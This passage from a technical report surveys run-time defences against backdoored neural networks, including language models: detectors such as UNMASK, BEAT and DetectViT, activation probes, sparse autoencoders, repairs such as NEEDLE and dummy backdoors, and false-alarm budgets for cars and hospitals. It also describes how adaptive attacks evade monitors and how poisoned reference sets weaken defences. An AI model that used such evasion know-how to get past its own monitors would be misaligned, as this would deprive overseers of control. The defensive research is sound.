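For text, a monitor can hide words instead. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this method to models that write by filling in blanks. Its detector, UNMASK, masks one token of the prompt at a time and measures the effect, so a long prompt can require many extra runs. On four retrained backdoored models, UNMASK's ROC-AUC was at least 0.97. Its threshold was set using 50 clean prompts, with a target false positive rate of 5%. Fifty prompts are too few to set a threshold for a much lower rate, because even one false alarm among them is 2%.

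How well a text detector works may also depend on what the backdoor makes the model do. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) examined BEAT, which checks whether an input changes the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. BEAT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.996 on backdoors that switch off refusals. It failed on models whose backdoors changed a classification, because those triggers had no such effect on refusals. BEAT would have the same problem with a model that sorts control-room messages by urgency.

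### Finding the part of the input that decides the output

Attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. A simple method is to cover one region of an image, run the model again and measure how much the probability of its original answer falls. Repeating this for every square of an 8 × 8 grid takes 64 extra runs and produces a map of each square's contribution. If the model labels a stop sign "speed limit" and that label depends almost entirely on a patch below the lettering, the patch may be a trigger.

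*IDEA* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to monitor AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. It measures how several candidate regions of the screen affect the agent's next action and reports the suspected region. In one test, the trigger was a faint noise pattern repeated across the whole screen, a type of trigger the developers had not used when designing the method. IDEA flagged 97.5% of the steps on which the agent acted on the trigger, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

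The developers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. When they repeated the calibration with different random selections of data, the average rate was slightly lower, but in the worst case the monitor flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. The statistical guarantee covers only the average over many calibrations, so an operator, who calibrates once, should leave a margin or check the threshold on a separate set of clean inputs.

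Attribution can also help after another monitor raises an alarm. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) combines it with a monitor of internal activations. In 499 of 500 cases, attribution identified the trigger, the word "image" or "images", as the main cause of the anomaly. A person reading the logs would be unlikely to suspect such a common word. Investigators can then test the suspected trigger on other inputs, and the results are evidence about every copy of the model.

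Attribution maps are less informative when the correct answer also depends on a small detail, such as the digit that distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign, because clean inputs then produce concentrated maps too. A trigger based on a photo filter or on the input's meaning may produce no compact region. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations of a model's output are often misleading and that small changes to the input can distort them.

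### Comparing responses with clean reference data

A monitor can avoid extra runs of the model by comparing statistics the model already produces with their usual range. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the patches. On a clean image, different heads favour different patches. A conspicuous sticker makes nearly all heads favour the same place, while a faint pattern over the whole image makes some heads concentrate their weight on a few patches and others spread it widely.

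DetectViT calculates two scores for every layer and keeps the highest value of each. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of heads. Two heads with all their weight on different patches have a similarity of 0, and two with all their weight on the same patch have a similarity of 1. The other score is the variance of the heads' entropies, which rises when some heads are much more concentrated than others. The threshold for each score is

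*τ* = *μ* + 3*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation on 128 clean reference images. An input that exceeds either threshold raises an alarm.

Huang and colleagues compared DetectViT with five other detectors. The table gives the range of results across three attacks on image classifiers.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
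| TeCo | 55–99% | 40–62% | 1.8–4.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 85–92% | 31–65% | 0.02–0.07 |
| PatchProc | 87–91% | 18–27% | 0.7–0.8 |
| DeDe | 50–64% | 23–28% | 0.02–0.10 |
| BackdoorIDS | 5–93% | 10–17% | 0.2–0.3 |
| DetectViT | 91–100% | 0.2–5.9% | 0.01–0.02 |

SCALE-UP did far worse in this comparison than in its developers' tests, raising false alarms on about a third to two thirds of clean images. The vision transformers may recognise brightened images better than the older networks did, so clean images keep their labels too. BackdoorIDS fell to 5% on a backdoor in the network's final classification stage, because it examines only the features that enter that stage. DetectViT did best, but its developers ran the comparison, so an independent test might rank the detectors differently.

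DetectViT's false positive rate depended heavily on the reference images. If clean scores followed a bell curve, each threshold would flag about 0.15% of clean images. For one model, the actual rate was 0.17% with wildlife photographs as the reference but 8.5% with food photographs. The detection rate hardly changed, so in that respect the method is robust to the choice of reference, as Huang and colleagues say. A carmaker also has to control false alarms, so it should calibrate on images from its own cameras, including ones taken at night and in bad weather.

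Attackers who knew the method could evade it, but doing so weakened the attack. On an image-captioning model, an adapted backdoor escaped detection completely, but its success rate on triggered images fell from 99% to 35%. Captions for clean images were almost as good as before. A backdoor that works on about a third of triggered scans would still be a serious concern for a hospital, although Huang and colleagues conclude that hiding the signals destroys the attack.

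They also acknowledge that DetectViT can't find triggers that are natural features of a scene, a weakness they say other run-time detectors share.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer. Let *μ₁* be the average activations on inputs that set off the backdoor and *μ₀* the average on all other inputs. The probe gives an input with activations *h* the score

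*s* = (*μ₁* − *μ₀*) · *h*

Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activations are (3, 1) with the backdoor active and (1, 1) without. The probe scores an input by taking the dot product of its activations with the difference between these averages, (2, 0). An input with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6 and one with (1.1, 2.0) scores 2.2, so a threshold of 4 would flag only the first. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds one dot product per input and no extra model runs.

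Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models from the TrojAI programme. For each backdoor, they trained a probe on every layer and recorded the highest ROC-AUC. The mean of these scores was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the models had learned to produce the target response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the trigger. The gap may arise because a model that doesn't have to respond yet carries less of a signal there.

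Probe performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the model had finished processing the input. To check that the probes weren't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers added that word to the clean texts. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, while probes on later layers still worked.

Each probe was trained on hundreds or thousands of inputs containing the trigger it later had to detect. An operator has no such examples, and one who knew the trigger could search the text for it directly. The experiment therefore shows that an active backdoor leaves a clear trace inside a model, but not that a probe trained on one trigger would detect another. Choosing the best layer by its test result also inflates the scores slightly.

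The activation monitor in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* instead flags departures from calibrated clean behaviour. On a model that matches pictures with text, it detected 92.4% of manipulated cases and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On a larger model whose backdoor caused refusals, it detected all 500 triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 2.6%.

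Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *hⱼdⱼ*

Each *dⱼ* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, *hⱼ* is the strength of that feature, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. One feature may correspond to dates and another to music. A monitor could raise an alarm when a feature associated with a trigger becomes active.

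In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether single autoencoder features could detect triggered prompts in language models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They measured how well features separated triggered prompts from other text, including ordinary translation requests, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of triggered cases a feature detects with the share of its activations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.0. In a middle layer of the larger model, the best feature for French scored 0.946. The score reached 1.000 when they raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%. In a later layer, without the extra examples, the best score was only 0.296.

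Antoun and colleagues selected the features by comparing them on prompts with and without the trigger, so their method also required knowing the trigger. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of the rarely active ones belongs to a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a separate test in which autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer gave no clear evidence of a backdoor feature, because harmless inputs changed the active features in a similar way.

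A feature that detects the trigger may also have little influence on the output. Antoun and colleagues found that removing some of the most reliable detecting features rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Such a feature can still be used to raise an alarm, but an operator shouldn't assume that switching it off will disable the backdoor.

### The false-alarm budget

At 108,000 camera frames an hour, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Even the lowest rate in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, 0.17%, would mean about 184 an hour, too many for a car to slow down each time.

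If the carmaker accepts one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor can wrongly flag only one frame in 108 million. Laboratory tests are far too small to demonstrate this. By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms on 2,000 clean images could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, or about 160 alarms an hour. To demonstrate the target rate, the carmaker would need about 324 million independent frames without a false alarm, which would take at least 3,000 hours of recordings.

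A monitor can raise fewer alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames and the errors are independent, the probability of five wrong flags in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. This works out to one false alarm in about 93,000 hours. Under the same assumption, a monitor that wrongly flags 2.5% of clean frames would still meet the target of one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

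Waiting for five flagged frames in a row takes at least 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.6 metres. The delay depends on how reliably the monitor flags triggered frames. If it flags 90% of them independently, five in a row take about seven frames on average, or 0.23 seconds. If it flags only half, the average is about 62 frames, or 2.1 seconds, although a few long waits raise that average. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h, only 1.9 seconds were available, so a monitor that flags half the triggered frames would raise the alarm too late about 40% of the time.

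The errors are not independent, however, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. A reflection that causes the monitor to flag one frame wrongly is likely to do the same in the next. Suppose the monitor still wrongly flags 1% of frames, but after one flagged frame the next has a 90% chance of being flagged too. The 1,080 flagged frames in an hour then form about 108 runs, and about two thirds of these last for at least five frames. The car would have about 71 false alarms an hour, instead of the one in 93,000 hours expected if the errors were independent. To find out how much the rule helps, a carmaker has to run the whole monitor on continuous recordings.

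Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining checks on the present input with checks on the recent past and on the trend into the near future. In their industrial experience, a single wrong output rarely leads directly to a hazard, because designers remove single points of failure. Persistent errors are more dangerous, since another fault may occur before they end. This design is well suited to detecting a sticker on a stop sign, which stays in view for many frames, but a five-frame rule would miss a trigger that appears in only one or two.

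Medical scans have no neighbouring frames to compare, but a hospital can tolerate a higher false positive rate than a car can. If a hospital's model reads 10,000 scans a month and five contain a trigger, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and a 95% true positive rate would flag about 105 scans, including nearly all of the five. That false positive rate would make the monitor useless in a car, but it can be valuable in a hospital because doctors could read 105 scans again.

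### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Many safety-critical systems already have a monitor for conditions in which the model may fail. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of threat in operation. An object, such as a dog on the road, may belong to a class absent from the training data. A camera fault or fog may degrade the image, or an object from a known class may look unusual, like an overturned truck. The model may also make ordinary errors on inputs like those in its training data, and an attacker may alter an input on purpose.

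Most research on such monitors is about detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs safely and fail on familiar ones. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs. The same reasoning applies to backdoors, since some triggers are ordinary objects. A monitor may rate a Post-it note on a stop sign as no more unusual than a patch of dirt.

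A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty may treat triggered inputs as safe. It raises an alarm when the model is unsure, but a backdoored model is usually confident when the trigger is present, as the *BadNets* detector was about the stop sign with the Post-it. STRIP instead perturbs the image and raises an alarm if the model remains too certain. An operator who wants to cover both fog and backdoors therefore needs both kinds of check. Ferreira and colleagues similarly warn that deliberate attacks are likely to fool generic monitors and need specific ones.

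False alarms are a problem for general monitors too. Kaakai and Raffi describe a monitor that Renault could use to supervise a weld-inspection model. It checks whether images are too dark, too bright or too blurred, and an independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. It caught 90% to 100% of the bad images, depending on the image defect, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. In a factory where nearly all images are good, the share of false alarms would probably be higher. These figures cover only the checks on single images, since checks over other timescales were still in development.

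Kaakai and Raffi also state that a monitor must not fail for the same reason as the model it supervises. Simple measurements of brightness and blur meet this requirement because they don't use the model. Most backdoor monitors run the model again or read its activations, so an attacker who controlled the training may also have influenced the monitor's measurements. A comparison with a map or another sensor avoids this dependence on the model.

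Monitors also need their own tests and maintenance. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing them with artificially altered inputs before deployment, keeping records in operation and recalibrating at set intervals. To test a backdoor monitor, the carmaker can plant harmless backdoors in copies of its model and check that the triggers set off the alarm. The records should include inputs that raised no alarm, at least for a limited time, because investigators will need them if the monitor misses an attack.

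### Rechecking the weights in service

Operators monitor inputs to detect the use of a backdoor. They can also run an integrity check to detect changes to the approved model, since such changes may introduce a backdoor after delivery. Childress and colleagues cite a demonstration in which attackers inserted a small malicious network at deployment, long after training had ended. The network worked on every triggered input and went unnoticed.

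The basic check compares the installed file's hash with the approved file's signed hash each time the system starts. This doesn't cover the copy of the weights in working memory, which an intruder or a hardware fault can change without changing the file. The system therefore has to rehash that copy as well.

Suppose the model occupies 100 megabytes and the computer can hash 500 megabytes a second. A full check takes 0.2 seconds, far longer than the interval between two frames. If the system divides the model into 300 blocks and checks one per frame, each check takes about 0.7 milliseconds and the system covers the whole model every 10 seconds. An altered model could drive a car for up to 278 metres at 100 km/h before the check found the change. The carmaker can shorten this time by using more computing power, or add the fast last-layer scan from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*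 between full checks.

Hash checks use almost none of the false-alarm budget, because a mismatch means that the data have changed. Even if the cause is a memory fault rather than an attack, the system should stop relying on the model. Comparing the model's outputs on a few stored test images cannot replace a hash check, because a backdoor leaves the outputs on clean images almost unchanged.

Like the publisher's signature, the check must cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. It must also run somewhere an intruder can't alter it, because a compromised computer could report the correct hash for the wrong model. One solution is attestation, in which a protected part of the hardware measures what is running and signs the result for another computer to verify. Childress and colleagues list cryptographic attestation of models as a direction for future work. They also warn that software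 checks could not detect malicious circuits in the chips that run neural networks.

Integrity checks are especially important where several customers share a server. According to Childress and colleagues, an architectural backdoor can let one user manipulate the results of others whose inputs are in the same batch. A hospital could then receive a wrong result for a scan that contains no trigger, and a monitor that examined only the hospital's scans would find nothing. The hospital can ask the supplier to process its scans separately and to prove which model is running.

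## What the system should do after an alarm

Unlike an offline scan, which flags a whole model before anyone depends on it, a monitor flags a single input in operation, when the system already relies on the suspect model and may have less than a second to respond.

### Rejecting or cleaning the input

The simplest response to a flagged input is rejection, which means discarding the model's output. A hospital can do this easily because a doctor can read the scan instead. A car approaching a stop sign has no such backup. If it discards the reading and continues at the same speed, it runs the stop sign, as the attacker wanted. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue that the system has to recover the correct label. They dismiss rejection too quickly, since a car can slow down without knowing what the sign says. But rejection is safe only if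 a fallback takes over before the system has to act.

Input cleaning alters the input to disable the trigger, then runs the model on the altered version. Reese and colleagues describe blurring the image or filtering out its finest detail, where many triggers lie. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the border. In tests by Ahlers and colleagues, it took 3 to 5 milliseconds, but the accuracy it restored on triggered German traffic signs ranged from 4% to 92%, depending on the trigger. ZIP rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. It needed at least 1.4 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time.

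### Correcting the model's internal activity

A system can also change the model's activations instead of the input. Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), which SRI developed for TrojAI, is a second neural network that compares the activations for a new image with those for 300 clean reference images. One version decides whether to reject the image. The other outputs corrected activations, which the original model then turns into a label. SRI trained both on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored.

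Reese and colleagues compare the two versions with simple weight pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights.

| Response | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, activation correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

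Correction let through about a third as many attacks as rejection. It also did less harm to clean models, probably because a wrongly flagged image can still get the right label after correction. The TrojAI report gives the fidelity of activation correction as 0.97 in its table but 0.94 in its text, without explaining the difference.

Fidelity combines the two things a defender wants, fewer successful attacks and unchanged accuracy. Let *A₀* and *A₁* be the attack success rates before and after the defence, and *C₀* and *C₁* the clean accuracies. Then

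fidelity = ((*A₀* − *A₁*) / *A₀*) × (*C₁* / *C₀*)

Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%. The first factor is 0.90 and the second is about 0.95, so the fidelity, their product, is about 0.85. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1.

Defences with the same fidelity score can pose different safety risks. A defence that removes a backdoor completely but lowers accuracy from 90% to 72% has a fidelity of 0.8, as does one that leaves accuracy unchanged and cuts attack success from 95% to 19%. The system would misread more than a quarter of ordinary signs after the first defence, and an attacker would still succeed about one time in five after the second. A safety case should therefore report accuracy and attack success rate as well as fidelity.

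PSMA needs a collection of backdoored models for a similar task, and SRI tested it only on patch triggers. In a separate test, attack success rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when PSMA's reference images came from a different domain, and to 0.26 when 5 of the 300 images contained triggers. An operator therefore has to protect the reference set as carefully as the model.

FIRE, which Ahlers and colleagues published in February 2026, does not need a collection of backdoored models. They assume that a trigger shifts the activations of at least one layer in roughly the same direction, whatever the image shows. If the system can estimate that shift, it can subtract the shift from the layer's activations and then run the remaining layers.

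1. Before deployment, the operator runs 100 clean images through the model and records the average activations at several layers.
2. When a monitor flags an image, FIRE updates the average activations of all flagged images so far. The difference from the clean average is one estimate of the shift.
3. FIRE makes a second estimate by comparing the flagged images with blurred and recoloured copies, because such changes tend to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture. It then averages the two estimates.
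4. It subtracts the result from the image's activations, starting with the earliest layer, and outputs the first label that differs from the original one. If no layer changes the label, the original label stands.

In the earlier linear-probe example, the shift is (2, 0), so an image with activations (2.8, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0.5).

The researchers tested FIRE on 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. They first gave it 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. At the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations, and the largest gap was 13 points. The best layer varied with the attack.

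FIRE's task is harder in operation because it must learn the shift from the flagged images themselves. On traffic signs with a small patch, it raised accuracy from 4% to 77% on the first flagged image and to 87% on the tenth. When the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image, it reached only 20% on the first and 42% on the tenth. FIRE did better than ZIP in 9 of the 21 combinations on the first flagged image and in all 21 by the tenth. It took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, but with small classifiers and a powerful data-centre graphics processor.

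A car that receives 30 frames a second would collect ten images in a third of a second. But ten frames of one stop sign all contain the sign as well as the trigger, so the estimated shift might include features of the sign. Subtracting it could then remove the evidence for "stop". A carmaker would have to test FIRE on continuous recordings to find out whether this happens.

FIRE also relies on another detector to flag inputs. Ahlers and colleagues tested it with some clean images among those flagged. Accuracy on the tenth image fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points when 10% of the images were clean, and by 4.3 when 20% were. The share could be much higher in service, as in the earlier hospital example, where about 100 of the 105 flagged scans were clean. FIRE would then estimate the shift mostly from scans without a trigger, and it might change correct results into wrong ones.

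It is therefore safer to consider a corrected label alongside the original than to replace the original with it. If the model first labels a sign "speed limit" and the corrected label is "stop", the car can prepare to stop while it gathers other evidence.

### Fallbacks and independent models

A fallback must work in time and without the suspect output, and it must also be tolerable when the alarm is false. If a car braked hard at every alarm, anyone who found a sticker that set off the monitor could use it to cause sudden braking, even if the car's model had no backdoor.

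Responding in stages reduces this problem. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can read a sign from 50 metres. On the first flagged frame, it slows at 1 metre per second squared for half a second while the monitor checks the next frames. If the alarm proves false, the car has lost less than 2 km/h. If the next frames confirm it, the car has travelled about 7 of the 50 metres and needs another 22 or so to stop at normal braking. The gentle first stage makes frequent false alarms much more tolerable, though not the dozens an hour that a poor monitor might produce.

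The system can also fall back on handing over to a person, but that person needs time to understand the situation. A doctor who receives a flagged scan has that time, but a driver who has not been watching the road may not. The car therefore has to slow down by itself before it asks the driver for help.

A second model can supply the missing reading if it does not share the backdoor. It should come from a different supplier and have different training data and starting weights. If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system cannot tell which. With three, it can take a majority vote, and two clean models will usually outvote one with a backdoor.

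A majority vote between suppliers' models can fail if the suppliers share a poisoned source. Reese and colleagues point out that most AI development relies on public datasets and pre-trained models that no single organisation can fully check. Suppose two of three suppliers used the same poisoned collection of road images, and the backdoor in each model works on 90% of signs carrying the trigger. If the two models fail independently, both misread 81% of those signs and outvote the clean model. If they tend to fail on the same images, the figure could approach 90%. A buyer should therefore compare the suppliers' component lists for shared datasets and base models before treating their products as independent.

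Ordinary errors also limit the usefulness of comparing two detectors. If each is right about 90% of the time, like the detector without a backdoor in *BadNets*, and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on about 18% of signs. A car cannot treat every such disagreement as an attack. It can act on the more cautious reading and stop if either detector reports a stop sign, though some of these stops will be unnecessary. A map or a radio signal from the junction may be a better second source, because a sticker on the sign cannot change it.

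### Discarding, retraining or repairing a model

If a slower examination confirms that a model flagged by a scan has a backdoor, the safest choice is to discard the model, provided its replacement does not come from the same base model or data.

Retraining from new random weights removes a backdoor that exists only in the old weights. The developer must first remove the poisoned examples from the training data, or the new model will learn the backdoor again. The developer must also check the architecture, because a backdoor built into it survives retraining. Retraining requires the full training set and enough computing power, and a hospital that bought a finished model usually has neither.

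Repair keeps the model and tries to remove only the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe several methods. Pruning deletes units that respond to a suspected trigger. Fine-tuning on a vetted clean dataset relies on the model gradually losing the backdoor. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher on clean inputs, and one version needed only 5% of the clean training data.

Selective amnesia is a more drastic method. The developer first retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the ability to do its proper task and the backdoor. The developer then restores the task by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled images. Because those images contain no trigger, the backdoor should not return. The developer does not need to know the trigger, and Reese and colleagues report that the method did better than earlier defences on both images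 and text.

Repair can damage a model that has no backdoor. In the comparison with PSMA, weight pruning left clean models with an accuracy of only 0.51. If backdoors are rare, a developer who pruned every flagged model would mostly harm clean ones.

Some backdoors are also designed to resist repair. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their undetectable backdoor based on digital signatures persists through the kind of further training used in fine-tuning. The TrojAI programme concluded that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still unsolved. Repair can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that no backdoor remains.

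### Repairs for language models

Several recent methods repair language models, and they differ mainly in what the defender has to know. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, compares average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction associated with the backdoor. It then edits the weights so that the model's layers can no longer add anything along that direction.

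Deleting the direction outright had a side effect. It overlapped with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the edited model gave more harmful answers. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions and makes the edit

*W′* = *W* − *u*(*bᵀW*) / |*u*|²

where *W* is a weight matrix and *u* is the part of *b* that does not overlap with the refusal directions. The edit removes everything the matrix contributes along *b* and leaves its contribution to refusals unchanged. If *b* lay entirely among the refusal directions, *u* would be zero and the edit would be impossible. NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, including 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code.

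A defender who knows the trigger can also use self-distillation, which trains the backdoored model on its own predictions. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a frozen copy of the model receives a prompt without the trigger, and a second copy receives the same prompt both with and without it. Training adjusts the second copy to match the frozen copy's predictions in both cases. The defender needs only a small set of ordinary prompts, without correct answers or a clean reference model.

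The trigger is often unknown. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A developer may therefore suspect a model without knowing what to repair.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a second backdoor. The researchers found that backdoors with the same goal change a model's activations in similar ways, even when one trigger is a random string and another is a writing style. The defender trains the model to respond to a known dummy trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger. The second step also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

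The table shows how often backdoors that switch off refusals still worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after different repairs.

| Repair | Random-string trigger | Writing-style trigger | Sentence-structure trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

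Across three model families, the method cut attack success rates from 55–93% to 0–7%. Each figure comes from only 99 prompts, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Iwahana and colleagues say the method largely preserved usefulness, but the repaired Mistral models' scores fell by about a tenth when the defence was applied after training.

The defender also has to know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that switched off refusals. A hazard analysis can suggest likely goals, such as hiding an alarm in a control room, but an attacker may have chosen a different one. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

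*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* does not need a known trigger. It searches for words that act like triggers and removes the neurons most closely tied to them, about 0.1% of the total. Across six models, it reports a relative cut in attack success of more than 95%, and the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. A relative cut of 95% would lower a 90% success rate to 4.5%, which may still be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly.

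*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor by merging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained on less than a tenth of the training data. It also adds neutral background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. In the best case reported, attack success fell by 98%. The defender needs some data known to be clean, and the added text becomes part of the system that has to pass validation.

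### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The evidence for all these repairs comes from experiments with particular attacks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that for some tasks a defender can neutralise any backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The defender can avoid running the model on the input the attacker chose. Suppose a control-room model predicts a pressure from one measurement *x*, and the true pressure is 2*x* + 1. An attacker has made the model output 0 when *x* is 5, although the correct output is 11. The defender instead runs the model on two random values, such as 1 and 2, and gets 3 and 5. The straight line through those two points gives 11 at *x* = 5. A random value may occasionally be another corrupted input, so the defender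 repeats the procedure many times and takes the median result.

When an input consists of several measurements, the defender picks two points that lie on a straight line with it. Each point must look like a random draw from the model's normal inputs, so that the attacker cannot predict which points the defender will query. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, queries only noisy copies close to the original input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood with almost no loss of overall accuracy, and the vote among the copies then returns the wrong label.

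The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with ordinary test data. The true relationship must also be close to a known simple form, such as a straight-line rule, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the defender must know how normal inputs are distributed. The method assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. The procedure must take fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could train one instead.

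The model must be very accurate even for straight-line rules. In the basic version, a model with *n* measurements must usually be within *d*/(20*n*) of the true rule for the corrected answer to be within *d*. With 50 measurements and a tolerated error of 10 units, that limit is 0.01 units. An improved version tolerates larger model errors if the noise in the real data is harmless.

The proof doesn't cover a car's sign detector, because no simple formula turns the pixels of a camera image into the label "stop". It might apply to a control-room model that predicts one quantity from a few sensors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real systems.

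### Evidence, warnings and revalidation

An alarm may give investigators their first example of the trigger, which a careless response can destroy. Before anyone repairs or replaces the model, the operator should save the original input, the model's output, the monitor's scores and an exact copy of the model with its digital fingerprint. If the trigger is a physical object, such as a sticker, someone should photograph and keep it. The record should also show what the fallback did, because it may need repair too.

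Saved inputs can help fix the model. Reese and colleagues suggest using a filter that takes little compute to reject suspicious inputs in operation, then analyzing them more slowly and correcting the model offline. A confirmed trigger also makes targeted repairs such as NEEDLE possible. Investigators should first check that the saved inputs carry a trigger, since a repair based on false alarms would target harmless features.

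The operator should quickly warn the supplier and everyone else who uses the model, and make any report the law requires. Publishing the trigger would let anyone exploit it before other users had a fix. The first warning can identify the model by its fingerprint and recommend a fallback, while the operator shares the trigger only with those who need it for testing. Developers who used the same dataset or base model also need the warning, even if their products have different names.

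A repaired model should be validated again, like a model changed by any other update. The clean tests should score each class separately, because a good average can hide damage to one kind of sign. For a language model, the tests should include refusals of harmful requests, since the NEEDLE paper found that a repair can weaken them. The monitor needs new thresholds if it reads activations that the repair has changed.

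The developer needs to test the repaired model on the known trigger, but that is not enough. If 300 independent images with the trigger produce no target behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the trigger's success rate is below about 1%. That result provides no evidence about a second backdoor and little about altered versions of the trigger. The developer should therefore test variations in size, position and wording, and scan the repaired model again. The scan's published error rates may not apply, because they were probably measured on unrepaired models. If the repair has erased the signs that the scan relies on, the scan could pass a model whose backdoor still works, so the developer should first try it on deliberately backdoored models that have gone through the same repair.

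## Which defences fit which system

A developer can rule out many of these methods by asking what access the system allows and how quickly it must respond. The table compares the main families of methods on five conditions. Abstaining means withholding the model's answer, which is possible only if something else can take its place.

| Method family | Weights | Training data | Clean reference set | Time per decision | Must the system be able to abstain? |
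|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hash checks | Model files | No | Approved fingerprints | Under a millisecond per block of weights | Yes, on a mismatch |
| Training-data inspection | Yes | Yes | No | Offline; one pass over the data | No |
| Architecture comparison | Model file | No | Trusted design | Offline; little computation | No |
| Weight analysis | Yes | No | Example models, clean and backdoored | Offline; milliseconds for the fastest scan | No |
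| Trigger or response search | Usually | Sometimes | Clean inputs | Offline; minutes to more than a day | No |
| Prediction counts (object detectors) | No, but unfiltered predictions | Class counts only | Clean images | Offline; hundreds of model runs | No |
| Disturbing the input | No | No | Depends on the method | Online; 5 to 100 extra model runs | Yes |
| Watching activations | Internal activity | No | About 100 clean inputs | Online; 10 to 20 milliseconds | Yes |
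| Correcting activations | Internal activity | No | 100 to 300 clean images | Online; 11 to 27 milliseconds | No |
| Independent source, such as a map or a person | No | No | No | Online; milliseconds to minutes | No |

A method that meets the conditions may still work badly on a particular model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks. How well a defence worked varied substantially with the experimental setup. The developer can therefore use the table to exclude methods, but has to test the remaining ones on models like its own.

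### A road-object detector in a car

A carmaker that buys an object detector with its weights, training data and training code can use nearly every method to check it offline. But on the road, the car has 33 milliseconds per frame and can't ignore a sign.

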